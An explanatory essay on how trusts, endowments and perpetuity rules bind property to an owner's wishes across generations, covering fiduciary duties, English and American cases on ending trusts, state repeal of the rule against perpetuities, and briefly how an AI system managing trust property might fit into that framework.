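# Can trusts and endowments bind AI-managed assets to human intentions over generations?

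## How does a trust keep property serving its owner's wishes?

In a trust, a trustee holds and manages property for the benefit of others or for a stated purpose. The settlor is the owner who creates the trust and sets its terms. The beneficiaries are the people entitled to benefit from the property and to enforce the terms in court. Trusts developed in England and spread through the common-law world, where families use them to pass on wealth, donors to support charities, and businesses to hold assets.

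Many trusts outlive the people who set them up, and some have no end date, so those who run them may never have met the person whose instructions they follow. Trust law has dealt with this difficulty for centuries, which makes it a natural place to look for ways to hold an AI system to a human owner's wishes if it ever manages the property.

### A family trust from creation to distribution

Suppose Ruth, a widow, owns $3 million in shares. She wants her son Daniel to live on the income and her two grandchildren to have the shares after his death, but she worries that he would spend the capital. She signs a trust instrument, a document that sets out these terms, makes them irrevocable and names a bank as trustee. Then she transfers the shares to the bank.

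The *Uniform Trust Code* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2000), a model statute that most US states have enacted in some form, requires little to create such a trust. Ruth must have the mental capacity to part with her property, show that she intends to create a trust and give the trustee duties to perform. The trust must have a definite beneficiary, with exceptions for charities, animals and certain other purposes, and the same person cannot be both sole trustee and sole beneficiary. Its purpose must be lawful, achievable and consistent with public policy. Even after Ruth signs the instrument, the trust does not exist until it holds property.

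Once the bank receives the shares, their ownership is split. The bank has legal title, so it can vote or sell the shares, and buyers deal with it as the owner. Daniel and the grandchildren have equitable title, a right to the benefit of the property that a court will enforce. Ruth now has neither. FindLaw's dictionary entry *Trust* defines a trust by this split. The bank invests the shares, keeps them apart from its own assets, keeps records and pays Daniel the income. It keeps doing this after Ruth dies. When Daniel dies, the bank hands the shares to the grandchildren and the trust ends.

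Three duties constrain the bank along the way.

- **Loyalty** requires it to run the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries. If the bank buys trust shares for itself, an affected beneficiary can generally have the sale undone, unless Ruth's terms, a court or that beneficiary approved it. The Maine Legislature's *Duty of loyalty* section carries the model wording unchanged.
- **Prudence** requires the care, skill and caution of a prudent person, judged by the purposes and circumstances of the particular trust. A trustee with special expertise must use it.
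- **Impartiality** requires due regard for each beneficiary's interest, which need not mean equal treatment. Daniel gains from high dividends and the grandchildren from growth, so the bank may not invest for one side alone unless Ruth asked it to.

These are fiduciary duties, or legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else. Ruth could loosen most of them in the trust instrument, but she could not release the bank from its duty to act in good faith or excuse it from liability for reckless indifference to the beneficiaries' interests.

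### Why written instructions run out

Ruth cannot replace the general duties with a rule for every situation. In *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, Sitkoff (2014) explains that nobody can anticipate every contingency, and that it is not feasible to write instructions for all the foreseeable ones. Strictly limiting the bank's powers would keep it from stealing or blundering, but it would also keep it from selling the shares of a failing company.

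Other remedies are also imperfect. Daniel cannot easily monitor the bank, because people often hire experts for skills they lack. Results are a poor guide, since the market may have caused a bad year. Performance pay only partly aligns the bank's interests with his. In Sitkoff's example, a real estate agent on a 5 percent commission has no reason to put in $100 of extra effort to raise a sale price by $1,000, because the agent's share of the gain is only $50. Economists call it an agency problem when one person makes discretionary, hard-to-observe decisions that affect another person's welfare.

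The law responds by giving trustees wide powers and letting courts review afterwards how they used them. The duties of loyalty and prudence are broad to allow for this review. In a dispute, the judge can fill gaps in the agreement by asking what the parties would have agreed had they foreseen the situation. Settlors therefore need to spell out only the contingencies that are likely or important enough to justify the trouble. According to Sitkoff, the threat of liability deters trustees from breaching their duties in the meantime.

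A trust is harder to police than a company because the trustee must satisfy both the settlor and the beneficiaries. Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, distinguishes the risk that a trustee will neglect the beneficiaries from a "temporal agency problem", the risk that the trustee will stop being loyal to the settlor's original wishes. Unlike an ordinary agent, who can ask the client when unsure, the bank cannot ask Ruth once she is dead. American law puts the settlor first, requiring the trustee to do its best for the beneficiaries within the limits the settlor set. English law does not necessarily do the same.

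Traditional doctrine, however, gives the settlor of a private trust no right to enforce it, even while alive, so enforcement falls to the beneficiaries. If the bank ignored an instruction that Daniel and the grandchildren also disliked, nobody with the right to sue would have a reason to do so.

### Who benefits and who can sue

Other legal forms fill these roles differently, and how long they last depends largely on whether someone has both the right and the motive to complain.

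| Form | Who benefits | Who can sue to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Private trust | Named people, or a class such as descendants | The beneficiaries |
| Charitable trust | The public | The state attorney general, people with a special interest and, in some states, the settlor |
| Purpose trust | No particular person; the trust serves a non-charitable aim | An enforcer whom the settlor or a court appoints |
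| Endowment | A charitable institution and the people it serves | Chiefly the state attorney general |
| Corporation | The shareholders | The corporation itself, or shareholders on its behalf |

A charitable trust needs a purpose that legally counts as benefiting the public, such as relieving poverty, promoting health or advancing education or religion. These categories derive from an English statute of 1601. A purpose trust pursues an aim outside that list, most commonly the care of a cemetery plot. At common law, nobody had authority to make the trustee follow its terms. The Uniform Trust Code provides for someone to enforce these trusts, though its suggested limit for most of them is 21 years.

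An endowment is a fund given to an institution on terms that limit how much it may spend or on what. The Utah Code's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2007), one state's version of a model law on charitable funds, excludes money that a university's board merely decides to set aside for the university's own use, so the restriction has to come from the donor. A donor's direction to "preserve the principal intact" makes the fund permanent, but it does not by itself stop the institution from spending whatever amount is prudent. Spending more than 7 percent of the fund's average value in a year is presumed imprudent, though the institution can rebut the presumption. A donor who wants a tighter cap must state it specifically.

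Corporations also separate owners from managers, and some have a social mission in their charters. Ho and Harding, in *Protecting Corporate Values*, argue that such missions are fragile because shareholders keep ultimate control. A large enough majority can usually rewrite the company's constitution, and unanimous shareholders can rewrite even its entrenched parts, so the mission lasts only while each new set of shareholders supports it.

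Their counterexample is the clothing company Patagonia. The founding family transferred all its voting shares to be held in perpetuity by a purpose trust under Oregon law, and gave the non-voting shares to an organization that works on environmental causes. A committee of at least three people directs the trustee, and at least one enforcer monitors both. None of them may receive distributions from the trust, so no shareholder stands to gain by voting to abandon the company's mission.

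Ho and Harding also claim that careful drafting can make a trust's purposes "legally immutable". This describes protection against shareholders and beneficiaries, but it is too strong if it means that no one can change the purposes. Ho and Harding themselves count courts' power to authorize actions beyond the instrument's original scope among the strengths of trusts. The Patagonia arrangement is also too recent to show what happens after several generations.

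### The case for and against the dead hand

Dead-hand control is the control that an owner's instructions have over property after the owner's death. According to a law article excerpted on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, freedom of disposition is the organizing principle of American inheritance law and enables dead-hand control to a degree "unique among modern legal systems".

One argument for trusts is that someone who may spend property or give it away while alive has a fair claim to decide where it goes at death, and to attach conditions. Ho and Harding add that some goals take longer than a lifetime, and people can pursue them only if the law lets them commit resources to a purpose that their successors cannot casually drop.

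In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson called it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation should have the use of the world free of claims by its predecessors. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, explains why charitable gifts raise the problem of control by past generations most sharply. A family gift mainly affects the giver and the receiver, whereas a charitable foundation tries to shape society according to one person's idea of the public good. Living citizens can tolerate each other's philanthropy because each is free to do the same in return, but they have no such opportunity to influence the past. Between 1985 and 2011, the number of US foundations rose from 31,171 to 92,990, and their assets grew from $95 billion to $641 billion after inflation.

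In *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, Lam (2019) imagines a law that lets people vote in every future election through their wills. Almost everyone would reject it, because the dead do not live with the results and are "perpetually underinformed" about technology, demography and moral change. Lam sees no good reason to treat wealth differently. He gives the example of Paul Smith's College in New York, which needed rescuing from insolvency. A donor offered $20 million if the college would add her name to its own, but an earlier bequest forbade a name change, and the courts upheld it.

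The voting analogy fits a giant foundation better than it fits Ruth, whose terms restrict money that Daniel might otherwise never have received. Lam also observes that founders cannot dictate business decisions after they die, though Patagonia's trust now comes close to allowing this. He takes the limit as a sign that the law already reflects the case against such control.

Lechterman's middle position seems the most defensible of these. It holds that dead-hand control is objectionable to the extent that past people could not judge distant conditions soundly, so the law should stop them from constraining the living on the basis of beliefs that have proved false. On this view, much depends on who corrects the instructions and how well. In practice, the corrections can be extensive. The law professor Adam Hirsch, reviewing Lawrence Friedman's essay *Immortal Longings* for Jotwell in 2025, concludes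 that in the long run charitable trusts preserve their founders' names but little of their visions. Private trusts can also fall short of their creators' plans. Britain's Thellusson trust, designed to accumulate income for decades, was worth only slightly more after 63 years than at the start, partly because lawsuits reduced the capital of trusts like it.

### When an AI system manages the property

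AI-managed assets are property for which an AI system in practice makes the investment or spending decisions, no matter who holds legal title. Ruth's bank could delegate its work to such a system at any of four levels.

1. **The AI advises.** It recommends trades or payments, and a bank officer weighs each recommendation and decides.
2. **The AI trades within limits.** The bank fixes the permitted investments and the size of each position, and the system buys and sells inside those bounds without asking.
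3. **The AI decides with nominal human sign-off.** An officer approves every decision but lacks the time or the knowledge to refuse one.
4. **The AI decides alone.** Nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect, whether it concerns what to buy or whom to pay.

The paperwork could look identical throughout, with the bank holding title and owing the same duties to Daniel and the grandchildren. But the job of filling the gaps in Ruth's instructions can shift from the officer to the software. When the AI only advises, the officer still makes those judgments. When the officer's sign-off is nominal, the software makes almost all of them, although the records still show a human decision.

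Ruth's wishes then survive only if two conditions are met. The AI system managing the property, or the people answerable for it, must follow her terms even when they are unclear or inconvenient. Courts must also keep enforcing those terms, and governments must keep respecting title to the property. Some writers expect automation to increase the demand for trusts, in which case many more families would depend on both conditions.

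## How long can an owner's instructions last?

Charitable trusts can last forever, but English judges developed a time limit for private family trusts like Ruth's in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. That limit applied almost everywhere in the United States until the 1980s. Most states have since abolished it or stretched it to centuries, while England has replaced it with a fixed period of 125 years.

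### The rule against perpetuities

The rule against perpetuities limits how long an owner can leave it uncertain who will own property. *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2005) gives the classic wording by the Harvard law professor John Chipman Gray. In substance, a gift is valid only if it must vest, if it vests at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the owner made it. A gift vests when it has an identified recipient and no remaining condition, even if that person must still wait for the money.

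Suppose Ruth leaves the income to Daniel for life and then the shares to whichever of his children reach 21, including any not yet born. This gift is valid. Daniel is alive when Ruth signs, so he is a "life in being". All his children will be born or conceived by the time he dies, and each will reach 21 or die within the next 21 years.

Now suppose Ruth changes the age to 25. Daniel might have another child and die while that child is under four, and the child's share would vest more than 21 years after Daniel's death. Under the traditional rule, this possibility makes the gift void from the start for all the children, including the two grandchildren Ruth already knows, because a gift to a class fails entirely if any member's share might vest too late.

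Courts looked at what could happen, however unlikely. Dukeminier and Krier's *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (2003) describes the "fertile octogenarian" problem. It arises when a will leaves income to a 70-year-old, then to that person's children for life, and then the capital to the grandchildren living when the last child dies. The law presumes that the 70-year-old can still have a child. That child might outlive everyone now alive by more than 21 years, so the gift to the grandchildren is void.

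A careful lawyer could still create a long trust under the rule. The people whose lives set the period do not have to benefit from the trust, so a settlor could name a dozen healthy babies and measure the period by the life of the last survivor. English lawyers used the living descendants of a monarch in the same way. With luck, such a trust could run for more than a century.

Dukeminier and Krier trace the odd length of the period to what a father could know about his heirs. English judges accepted his wish to keep family land from an incompetent son, since he could judge the relatives he knew, but he could know nothing about people not yet born. The judges therefore let him control the property during the lives of people he might have known, and later added the childhood of the next generation.

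### From the fee tail to the Duke of Norfolk's Case

Landowners had been trying to keep estates in the family for centuries before judges settled on this limit. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) traces the contest to 1285, when an English statute made the fee tail possible. Land held in fee tail passed to the eldest heir in each generation, and no holder could sell it free of the next heir's claim. By the fifteenth century families held much of England's land this way, and a lender who accepted such land as security could lose it when the borrower died.

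Judges eventually let the holder free the land from the family's claims through a sham lawsuit. The holder arranged for a friendly plaintiff to sue for the land, deliberately lost, and then got it back. In theory the heirs could recover land of equal value from a third party who had taken part in the suit, but the parties chose someone who owned no land. Landowners' lawyers responded with new ways to keep land in the family, and the courts struck down some and allowed others.

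The Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682 supplied a more general test. The Earl of Arundel had put one estate in trust for his second son, Henry. The eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incapacitated, and if he died without a male heir and Henry inherited the earldom, the estate was to pass to a younger brother, Charles. Thomas died childless, but Henry kept the estate, and Charles sued. Lord Nottingham, the Lord Chancellor, upheld Charles's claim because the uncertainty over who would get the estate was bound to end within Thomas's lifetime.

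When Henry's lawyers asked what limit would replace the old boundaries, Nottingham declined to set one, but later courts did. A 1732 decision allowed a "reasonable time" after a life in being, a 1736 decision accepted 21 years for a beneficiary's childhood, and the House of Lords confirmed the full rule in 1833.

### Limits on accumulating income

The rule against perpetuities controls when ownership must become certain. It does not require a trustee to spend anything in the meantime, so compound interest can make a fund very large within the permitted period. At 5 percent a year, £1,000 grows to about £131,500 in 100 years.

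Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, tried to use this to found an enormous family fortune. He left land and about £600,000 in trust and told the trustees to reinvest all the income until the death of the last son, grandson or great-grandson who was alive or conceived when he died. His senior male descendants would then receive the fund. The courts upheld the will because these descendants all counted as lives in being, which satisfied the rule. The last of them died in 1856. At 5 percent a year, £600,000 would by then have grown to about £10.7 million.

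Parliament did not wait to see. The Accumulations Act 1800, often called the Thellusson Act, left owners a choice of four periods for piling up income:

- the settlor's own life
- 21 years after the settlor's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or conceived at that death
- the childhood of anyone who would have received the income if adult.

The fortune that had alarmed Parliament never appeared.

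Benjamin Franklin's plan was more public-spirited and ran for longer. In a 1789 addition to his will, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young married craftsmen at 5 percent interest. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the loan each year, and the managers would lend the money again. Because the plan's purpose was charitable, the rule against perpetuities did not block it.

Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. He wanted the cities to spend £100,000 of that on public works and to keep lending the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years. The text of the will on ExplorePAHistory gives the final sum for Boston as £4,061,000, which is £31,000 multiplied by 131. Boston's inhabitants would control £1,061,000 of it and the state government the rest. He made the same plan for Philadelphia.

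The table compares that plan with the balances around 1990, using the exchange rate of Franklin's day, about $4.44 to the pound. The growth rates are 200-year averages that account for the large withdrawal halfway through.

| | Balance after 200 years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin's plan, for each city | about $18 million | 4.2% |
| Boston | about $4.5 million | 3.5% |
| Philadelphia | about $2 million | 3.1% |

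*How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia...* (Mental Floss) reports both final balances. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) gives a lower figure for Philadelphia, $520,000, which covers only the city's share.

Franklin's arithmetic was right, but it assumed that the managers could keep every pound on loan at 5 percent for two centuries, with no defaults or expenses. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?* attributes part of the shortfall to the decline of apprenticeship, which left fewer of the borrowers Franklin had in mind. The cities loosened the loan rules over time. Yenawine's 1995 dissertation, *Benjamin Franklin's Legacy of Virtue*, also mentions abuse of the funds and court intervention. These problems reduced the Boston fund's annual growth by less than one percentage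 point, but over 200 years that removed three quarters of the expected balance.

The spending also drifted from Franklin's suggestion of practical improvements such as pavements. Philadelphia gave $133,076 of its first-century money to the Franklin Institute, now a science museum, and Boston's fund led to a technical school that opened in 1908. In 1990, Philadelphia first planned to spend its $520,000 on promoting tourism. After a public outcry, a panel recommended educating young people in trades and applied science, which was much closer to what Franklin had wanted.

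In the mid-twentieth century Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts to accumulate most of their income for between 500 and 1,000 years. The money would then go to Pennsylvania, where he hoped it would replace taxes. At 4 percent a year, $1 million becomes about $330 trillion in 500 years, roughly three times the world's current annual output. The Unitarian Universalist Association, which was entitled to a small part of the income, asked the courts for all of it. In 1979 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the trusts stand but agreed that accumulating income on this scale was unreasonable, so the income had to be paid out.

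A minimum payout is another way to limit a fund's growth, but the rate needed depends on the fund's returns. US tax law requires most private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. A fund that earns 5 percent and then pays out 5 percent of the total stays almost level. If it earns 30 percent with the same payout, it grows by 23.5 percent a year and is about 68 times as large after 20 years. To hold it steady, the payout would have to be about 23 percent.

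A payout rule set for ordinary returns stops limiting growth when returns are very high. The 7 percent guideline for endowments would make this worse by discouraging larger payouts. A fund that earned 30 percent and spent 7 percent would still grow about 45-fold in 20 years. No ordinary endowment earns 30 percent for that long, so the example matters mainly for the fast-growing, automated economy in which Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect savers to rely on trusts.

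### How American states gave up the limit

Reformers first tried to make the rule less harsh. In 1947 Pennsylvania told its courts to judge a gift by what actually happened, an approach known as "wait and see". Ruth's gift at age 25 would then survive unless Daniel left a very young child. In the 1980s a model statute offered a simpler test that gave gifts 90 years to vest.

Dukeminier and Krier think the simpler 90-year test did unintended damage. It replaced a period based on a principle about whom an owner could know with just a number, which legislators could easily increase. Washington chose 150 years, Florida 360 and Wyoming 1,000. The law professor Adam Hirsch told Dukeminier he was sure Florida's figure was arbitrary, and one story, possibly invented, was that legislators had multiplied 90 by four.

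Other states dropped the limit altogether. Idaho and Wisconsin had done so by 1969, and South Dakota followed in 1983 with a thirteen-word statute, according to *Trust the Process* (Kraning 2025). South Dakota had already attracted Citibank's credit card business by removing its cap on interest rates. But few people created perpetual trusts in these three states until Congress changed the tax law in 1986.

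Until then, wealthy families could avoid estate tax by giving each generation only the income from a trust. When a child died, the child's right to income ended, so there was no transfer to tax. Congress responded with a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but exempted the first $1 million from each donor. Money placed in a trust under that exemption stays free of the tax for as long as the trust lasts. Congress left the states to decide how long that could be, so a trust in a state that allows perpetual trusts can avoid the tax forever.

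At the current top rate of 40 percent, a fortune taxed at three successive generations keeps 21.6 percent of its value, so an exempt trust with the same investments would end up more than four and a half times as big. The exemption has also grown, and by 2026 a married couple could put $30 million into such a trust (Rios 2026, *The Rockefellers Will Pay No Estate Tax Again This Generation*).

States then competed for trust business. Delaware repealed its rule in 1995 to stop trust money from moving to South Dakota and Wisconsin, and New Jersey repealed its own to let its banks sell the same "dynasty trusts" as rivals elsewhere. There is little sign that the public asked for these changes. Nevada voters rejected perpetual trusts in 2002, though the state now allows trusts to last more than 300 years.

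Sitkoff and Schanzenbach measured the effect using the reports that banks and other institutional trustees file with federal regulators. They compared trust assets in states that repealed the rule with those in states that kept it, before and after each repeal. On average, repeal raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20 percent. Seventeen states repealed the rule during the period, which implies that roughly $100 billion had moved by 2003, about a tenth of trust assets reported that year. The $100 billion is a central estimate with a margin of error, and the reports do not show how much of the money went into perpetual trusts.

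Their results also suggest that tax was the motive. States that taxed the income of trusts from other states saw no noticeable gain from repeal. The states that did gain collected no income tax from the new trusts, so the direct benefits went to local banks, trust companies and lawyers, who had lobbied for the change.

By late 2022, at least 35 states and the District of Columbia allowed private trusts to last 300 years or more. The table is based on a count by Kalena Thomhave and Chuck Collins of the Institute for Policy Studies, as reported by Nonprofit Quarterly.

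| Limit on a private trust | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| None | Alaska, Arkansas, Idaho, Kentucky, Missouri, New Hampshire, New Jersey, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota, Wisconsin |
| None, except for land | Delaware (110 years for land), New Mexico (360 years for land) |
| 300 years or more | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Georgia, Mississippi (110 years for land), Nevada, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Wyoming |
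| None, if the settlor opts out of the rule | Hawaii, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Michigan, Nebraska, North Dakota, Ohio, Virginia, District of Columbia |

Cronan counted only five states that still had the traditional rule in 2023.

Nobody publishes a reliable total for the money in perpetual trusts. The best recent figure is for South Dakota, where trust companies held $814 billion at the end of 2024, nearly five times the total ten years earlier. That figure includes trusts that aren't perpetual, and some of the increase came from rising markets. *Tax Dodgers Stashing $814 Billion in South Dakota Trusts* (Dakota Free Press, 2025) quotes it from The Wall Street Journal, which took it from state data. The state had 114 trust companies in May 2026, according to the South Dakota Division of Banking's *Division of Banking Industry Overview* (2026).

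### England's fixed limit

England also found the old rule too complicated, but kept a limit. Under the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009, which took effect in April 2010, gifts in most new private trusts must vest within 125 years, and a settlor cannot choose a longer period. Courts wait to see whether a gift vests in time. The Law Commission, an official body, proposed 125 years in 1998 because it was probably the longest period lawyers could already obtain by using royal lives.

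The same Act removed the limits on accumulation that dated from Thellusson's will, so a private trust can now save all its income for the full 125 years. Charities can last forever, but a settlor can generally require them to accumulate income only for 21 years or for the settlor's lifetime. A new English charity would need permission from a court or the Charity Commission to copy Franklin's 200-year plan.

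### The dispute over perpetual trusts

Critics argue that perpetual trusts will turn today's inequality into a permanent class system. *Of Piketty and Perpetuities* (Kades 2019) builds on economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the relatively equal incomes of the decades after 1945 were a historical exception. Kades argues that if inequality is returning to its earlier, higher level, this is a bad time to remove the limits on inherited wealth. *A New Feudalism* (Kades 2022) adds interviews with lawyers for very rich clients. Some of these clients are already setting up trusts to support their descendants indefinitely.

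Kades and Cronan disagree about the remedy. Kades first proposed special taxes and held back from calling for the old rule's return, according to a review in Jotwell. According to an excerpt on TaxProf Blog, he now wants the rule back and thinks Congress must act because states compete to offer the loosest terms. Cronan compares perpetual trusts to the fee tail and wants states to make long trusts easier to change or end, as English judges once did with the fee tail. He offers a model statute and suggests how courts could reinterpret existing ones. Kades's case for federal action is stronger, because a state that tightened its law alone would probably lose trust business to other states, and competition for that business is how the limits disappeared.

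Perpetual trusts are less certain to create lasting dynasties. The law professor Lawrence Waggoner calculated that an average trust would have about 114,500 living beneficiaries after 350 years. If the family starts with one couple, it grows by a little over 3 percent a year, and a trust that grows more slowly than that after taxes, fees and payouts will have less for each descendant over time. Thellusson's and Franklin's funds suggest that such growth is harder to sustain than it looks. But if returns stayed near 30 percent, the trust would grow much faster than the family.

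Defenders of perpetual trusts can point out that one of the old rule's main purposes has largely gone. The fee tail kept land off the market, but a modern trustee can usually sell any asset and buy another, even in a perpetual trust. The rule also invalidated sensible gifts because of absurd possibilities, and it caught out lawyers as well as their clients. Dukeminier and Krier consider it possible that the rule was outdated before 1986 but that nobody had enough reason to campaign against it until the tax changed. Supporters can add that a long trust need not be rigid, since trustees and beneficiaries can often change its terms.

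These are good reasons to replace the old rule, but weaker reasons to have no limit. England's 125-year limit avoids the fertile octogenarian problem just as well as repeal does. There is also little evidence that owners wanted to control their descendants forever, since few did so in the three states that allowed it before there was a tax advantage. In most of the United States, Ruth could now write instructions for great-great-grandchildren she will never meet, who would share about 6 percent of her genes on average.

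## When can beneficiaries and trustees change a family trust?

Beneficiaries or trustees can sometimes end a trust early or change its terms, even if the law would let it last for centuries. As a starting rule, English law lets adult beneficiaries who together hold every interest in a trust end it whenever they all agree, but most US states do not allow this if the trust still serves a purpose that mattered to the settlor.

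### The English rule: Saunders v Vautier

The English rule comes from an 1841 case. A testator left East India stock in trust for Daniel Vautier and told the trustees to reinvest the dividends until Vautier was 25, then give him everything. Vautier came of age at 21, wanted to marry and asked to receive the fund immediately. Getzler (2009) explains in *Transplantation and Mutation in Anglo-American Trust Law* that the judges let him have it because the will named nobody else to take the stock if he died before 25. The stock was already his, and he could waive a delay that was only for his benefit.

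Later judges extended the rule to groups. *The Rule in Saunders v. Vautier* (Waters, 2023), a report that Alberta's law reform institute commissioned in 1969, gives the example of $30,000 left to A at 26, or to B if A dies younger. Neither owns the fund alone, but between them they hold every possible claim to it, so once both are adults they can demand the money together, whatever the settlor or the trustees wanted. In England, Daniel and the two grandchildren could end Ruth's original trust as soon as the younger grandchild turned 18. Daniel could then take his share in cash, which is what Ruth set out to prevent.

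Most family trusts avoid this result because at least one beneficiary is a child or not yet born, and so cannot consent. When a trust gives the money to A's children if A dies before 26, A usually cannot break the trust. The wording also matters, because "To A $20,000 payable at 25" is an immediate gift with a late payment date, which A can normally collect on reaching adulthood, whereas "To A at 25 $20,000" normally gives A nothing until 25.

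The Variation of Trusts Act 1958 made English trusts easier to change. It lets a court consent to new terms on behalf of children and the unborn if those terms benefit them, even when the settlor clearly intended otherwise.

Grant objects in *Saunders v Vautier is bad law and should be repealed* that a chronically ill adult could end a trust meant to provide food and housing and spend the money on drugs. This could happen if that adult were mentally competent and the only beneficiary. A settlor with good legal advice would prevent it by naming someone else to receive whatever remained.

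### The American rule: Claflin v. Claflin

Wilbur Claflin of Massachusetts left his son Adelbert a third of the residue of his personal estate in stages: $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for the rest. Nobody else had any interest in the money, so his claim closely resembled Vautier's, but the state's highest court rejected it in 1889. Justice Field reasoned in *Claflin v. Claflin* that owners may attach any conditions to a gift that do not break the law or offend public policy. He also thought this condition served a purpose, since Adelbert was less likely to squander the money while the trustees held it. The protection was incomplete, because Adelbert could still sell his right to the later payments and his creditors could seize it.

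The same court later applied this reasoning to several beneficiaries acting together. In *Young v. Snow* it refused to end a trust set to run for twenty years after the founder's death, although the trustee had given a qualified assent. By 1950, a New Jersey judge in *Speth v. Speth* found the American decisions rejecting the English rule more persuasive. These cases led to the material purpose test, under which beneficiaries cannot end a trust by themselves, even unanimously, while it still serves a purpose that was important to the settlor.

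### Why the two countries diverged

English judges reasoned that a direction to withhold an absolute gift contradicted the gift, because the beneficiary already owned the property. American judges saw no reason to stop a giver from attaching conditions, since the giver had been free to give nothing at all.

Debt helps explain the American preference. By some estimates that Getzler cites, a nineteenth-century American man could expect to become insolvent at least once. Families wanted to protect money from creditors, and American courts let them use spendthrift trusts, in which the beneficiary cannot sell their interest in the trust and creditors cannot seize it. In 1875 Justice Samuel Miller of the US Supreme Court defended a parent's right to protect a child from the child's "own improvidence". Field relied on a Massachusetts spendthrift case when he ruled against Adelbert.

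Getzler suggests two further explanations. The first is that families who had made fortunes in open markets wanted to shelter them from those markets, and that Massachusetts judges were close to such families. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a Supreme Court justice, joined the *Claflin* decision, and *Re-Enacting the Judicial Philosophy of Oliver Wendell Holmes, Jr* (Mumford, 2026) uses manuscripts to examine his role. The second explanation is that Americans used law to do what English families did by custom. English heirs were legally free to break up the estate, but their families often pressed them to put it back into trust for the next generation, so this freedom mattered less than it seemed.

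Rich English families have lived comfortably with *Saunders v Vautier*, which the explanation from custom accounts for but the explanation from wealth does not. According to Getzler, these families now value the rule because it helps them rearrange trusts to save tax. If the explanation from wealth is right, there might be more resistance to *Claflin* in states with less old money, but Getzler says this still needs state-by-state research.

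### Changing a trust for university fees

Suppose Ruth also put $1 million into a perpetual trust in a state that follows the Uniform Trust Code. The bank may use the money only to pay her descendants' university fees. Eighty years later, few universities remain, and most people train for skilled work through employers and short courses. Ruth and Daniel are dead. Ruth's living descendants are twelve adults and five minors, and more are yet to be born. The fund keeps growing, but hardly any of them can claim from it.

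The family and the bank have five possible routes to a change.

| Route | Who can start it | What they must show | Whose wishes guide the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (section 411) | A beneficiary, the trustee or a living settlor | All beneficiaries agree, and no material purpose stands in the way; if the settlor agrees too, material purpose is no obstacle | The beneficiaries', within the settlor's main purposes |
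| Deviation (section 412) | A beneficiary or the trustee | The settlor did not anticipate the circumstances, and the change furthers the trust's purposes | The settlor's, as the judge infers them |
| Settlement out of court (section 111) | The people whose consent a court settlement would need | They all agree, and the terms are ones a court could approve | The parties', within the settlor's main purposes |
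| Decanting | The trustee | The trustee has enough discretion over payments and acts within its fiduciary duties | The trustee's, guided by the original purposes |
| Moving the trust | The trustee | The new location suits the trust, and no current or next-in-line beneficiary objects | The trustee's, subject to that veto |

**Consent.** If universities had collapsed during Ruth's lifetime, she and all the beneficiaries could have agreed to change or end the trust, even if this conflicted with its material purpose. Some states give a judge more say. The Maine Legislature's *§411*, for example, also requires the court to find that the change is in the beneficiaries' best interests. After Ruth's death, the descendants need a judge to find that their plan is consistent with every material purpose of the trust. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 411* applies this test today in the state where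 Adelbert lost.

The Code's official comments, reproduced by the Kansas Judicial Council, advise judges not to infer a material purpose too readily. There should normally be evidence of a particular concern, such as doubts about a beneficiary's judgment or maturity. Ruth limited the trust to university fees, which suggests such a concern. A judge would probably refuse if her descendants asked to end the trust and divide the money, but could reasonably find that adding professional training still served her purpose.

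Someone must also consent for children and unborn descendants. Another beneficiary with similar interests can often do this when the family wants to modify the trust, but rarely when it wants to end it, because money the adults divide now won't be left for later descendants. The court can appoint an independent representative instead. It can also approve a plan over one beneficiary's objection if the plan protects that person's interest, perhaps by buying an annuity.

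State laws differ on how much a spendthrift clause matters. Lawyers often include one with little thought, so under the Code's original text, judges were not to presume it was a material purpose. Kansas's drafting committee struck out the word "not", which reversed the rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Sec. 411* makes the clause one factor for the court to consider. A standard clause that Ruth barely noticed could therefore decide whether her descendants can change the trust.

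The bank or a single descendant can ask a court for **deviation**, a change to the trust's terms because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate. Nobody else has to consent. Ruth's family could argue that such circumstances have arisen, whereas Field stressed in *Claflin* that nothing had happened which the testator did not anticipate. The court may change who receives money, what they receive it for, and how the bank manages it. It must follow the settlor's "probable intention" as far as practicable.

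The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe that intention. Ruth's instruction fits several different aims:

- If she valued universities for their own sake, the bank should keep the money for descendants who attend the few that remain.
- If she valued education, it should pay for courses and apprenticeships.
- If she wanted her descendants to become independent, it could also pay for tools or help them start a business.
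- If she mainly wanted to keep money away from idle heirs, it should pay only those who study or work.

Letters or notes from Ruth might help the judge choose. Without them, the judge must guess what she would have thought about conditions decades after her death.

If universities disappeared, the trust's stated purpose might become impossible, and under section 410 of the Code a trust ends to the extent that this happens. A judge could avoid that result by treating university fees as a means to some wider purpose. If the judge ends the trust under section 412, the Code requires the trustee to distribute the money consistently with the trust's purposes. Illinois gives the family more control, because under the Illinois General Assembly's *Sec. 412* the court divides the property as the beneficiaries agree and decides the division only if they cannot.

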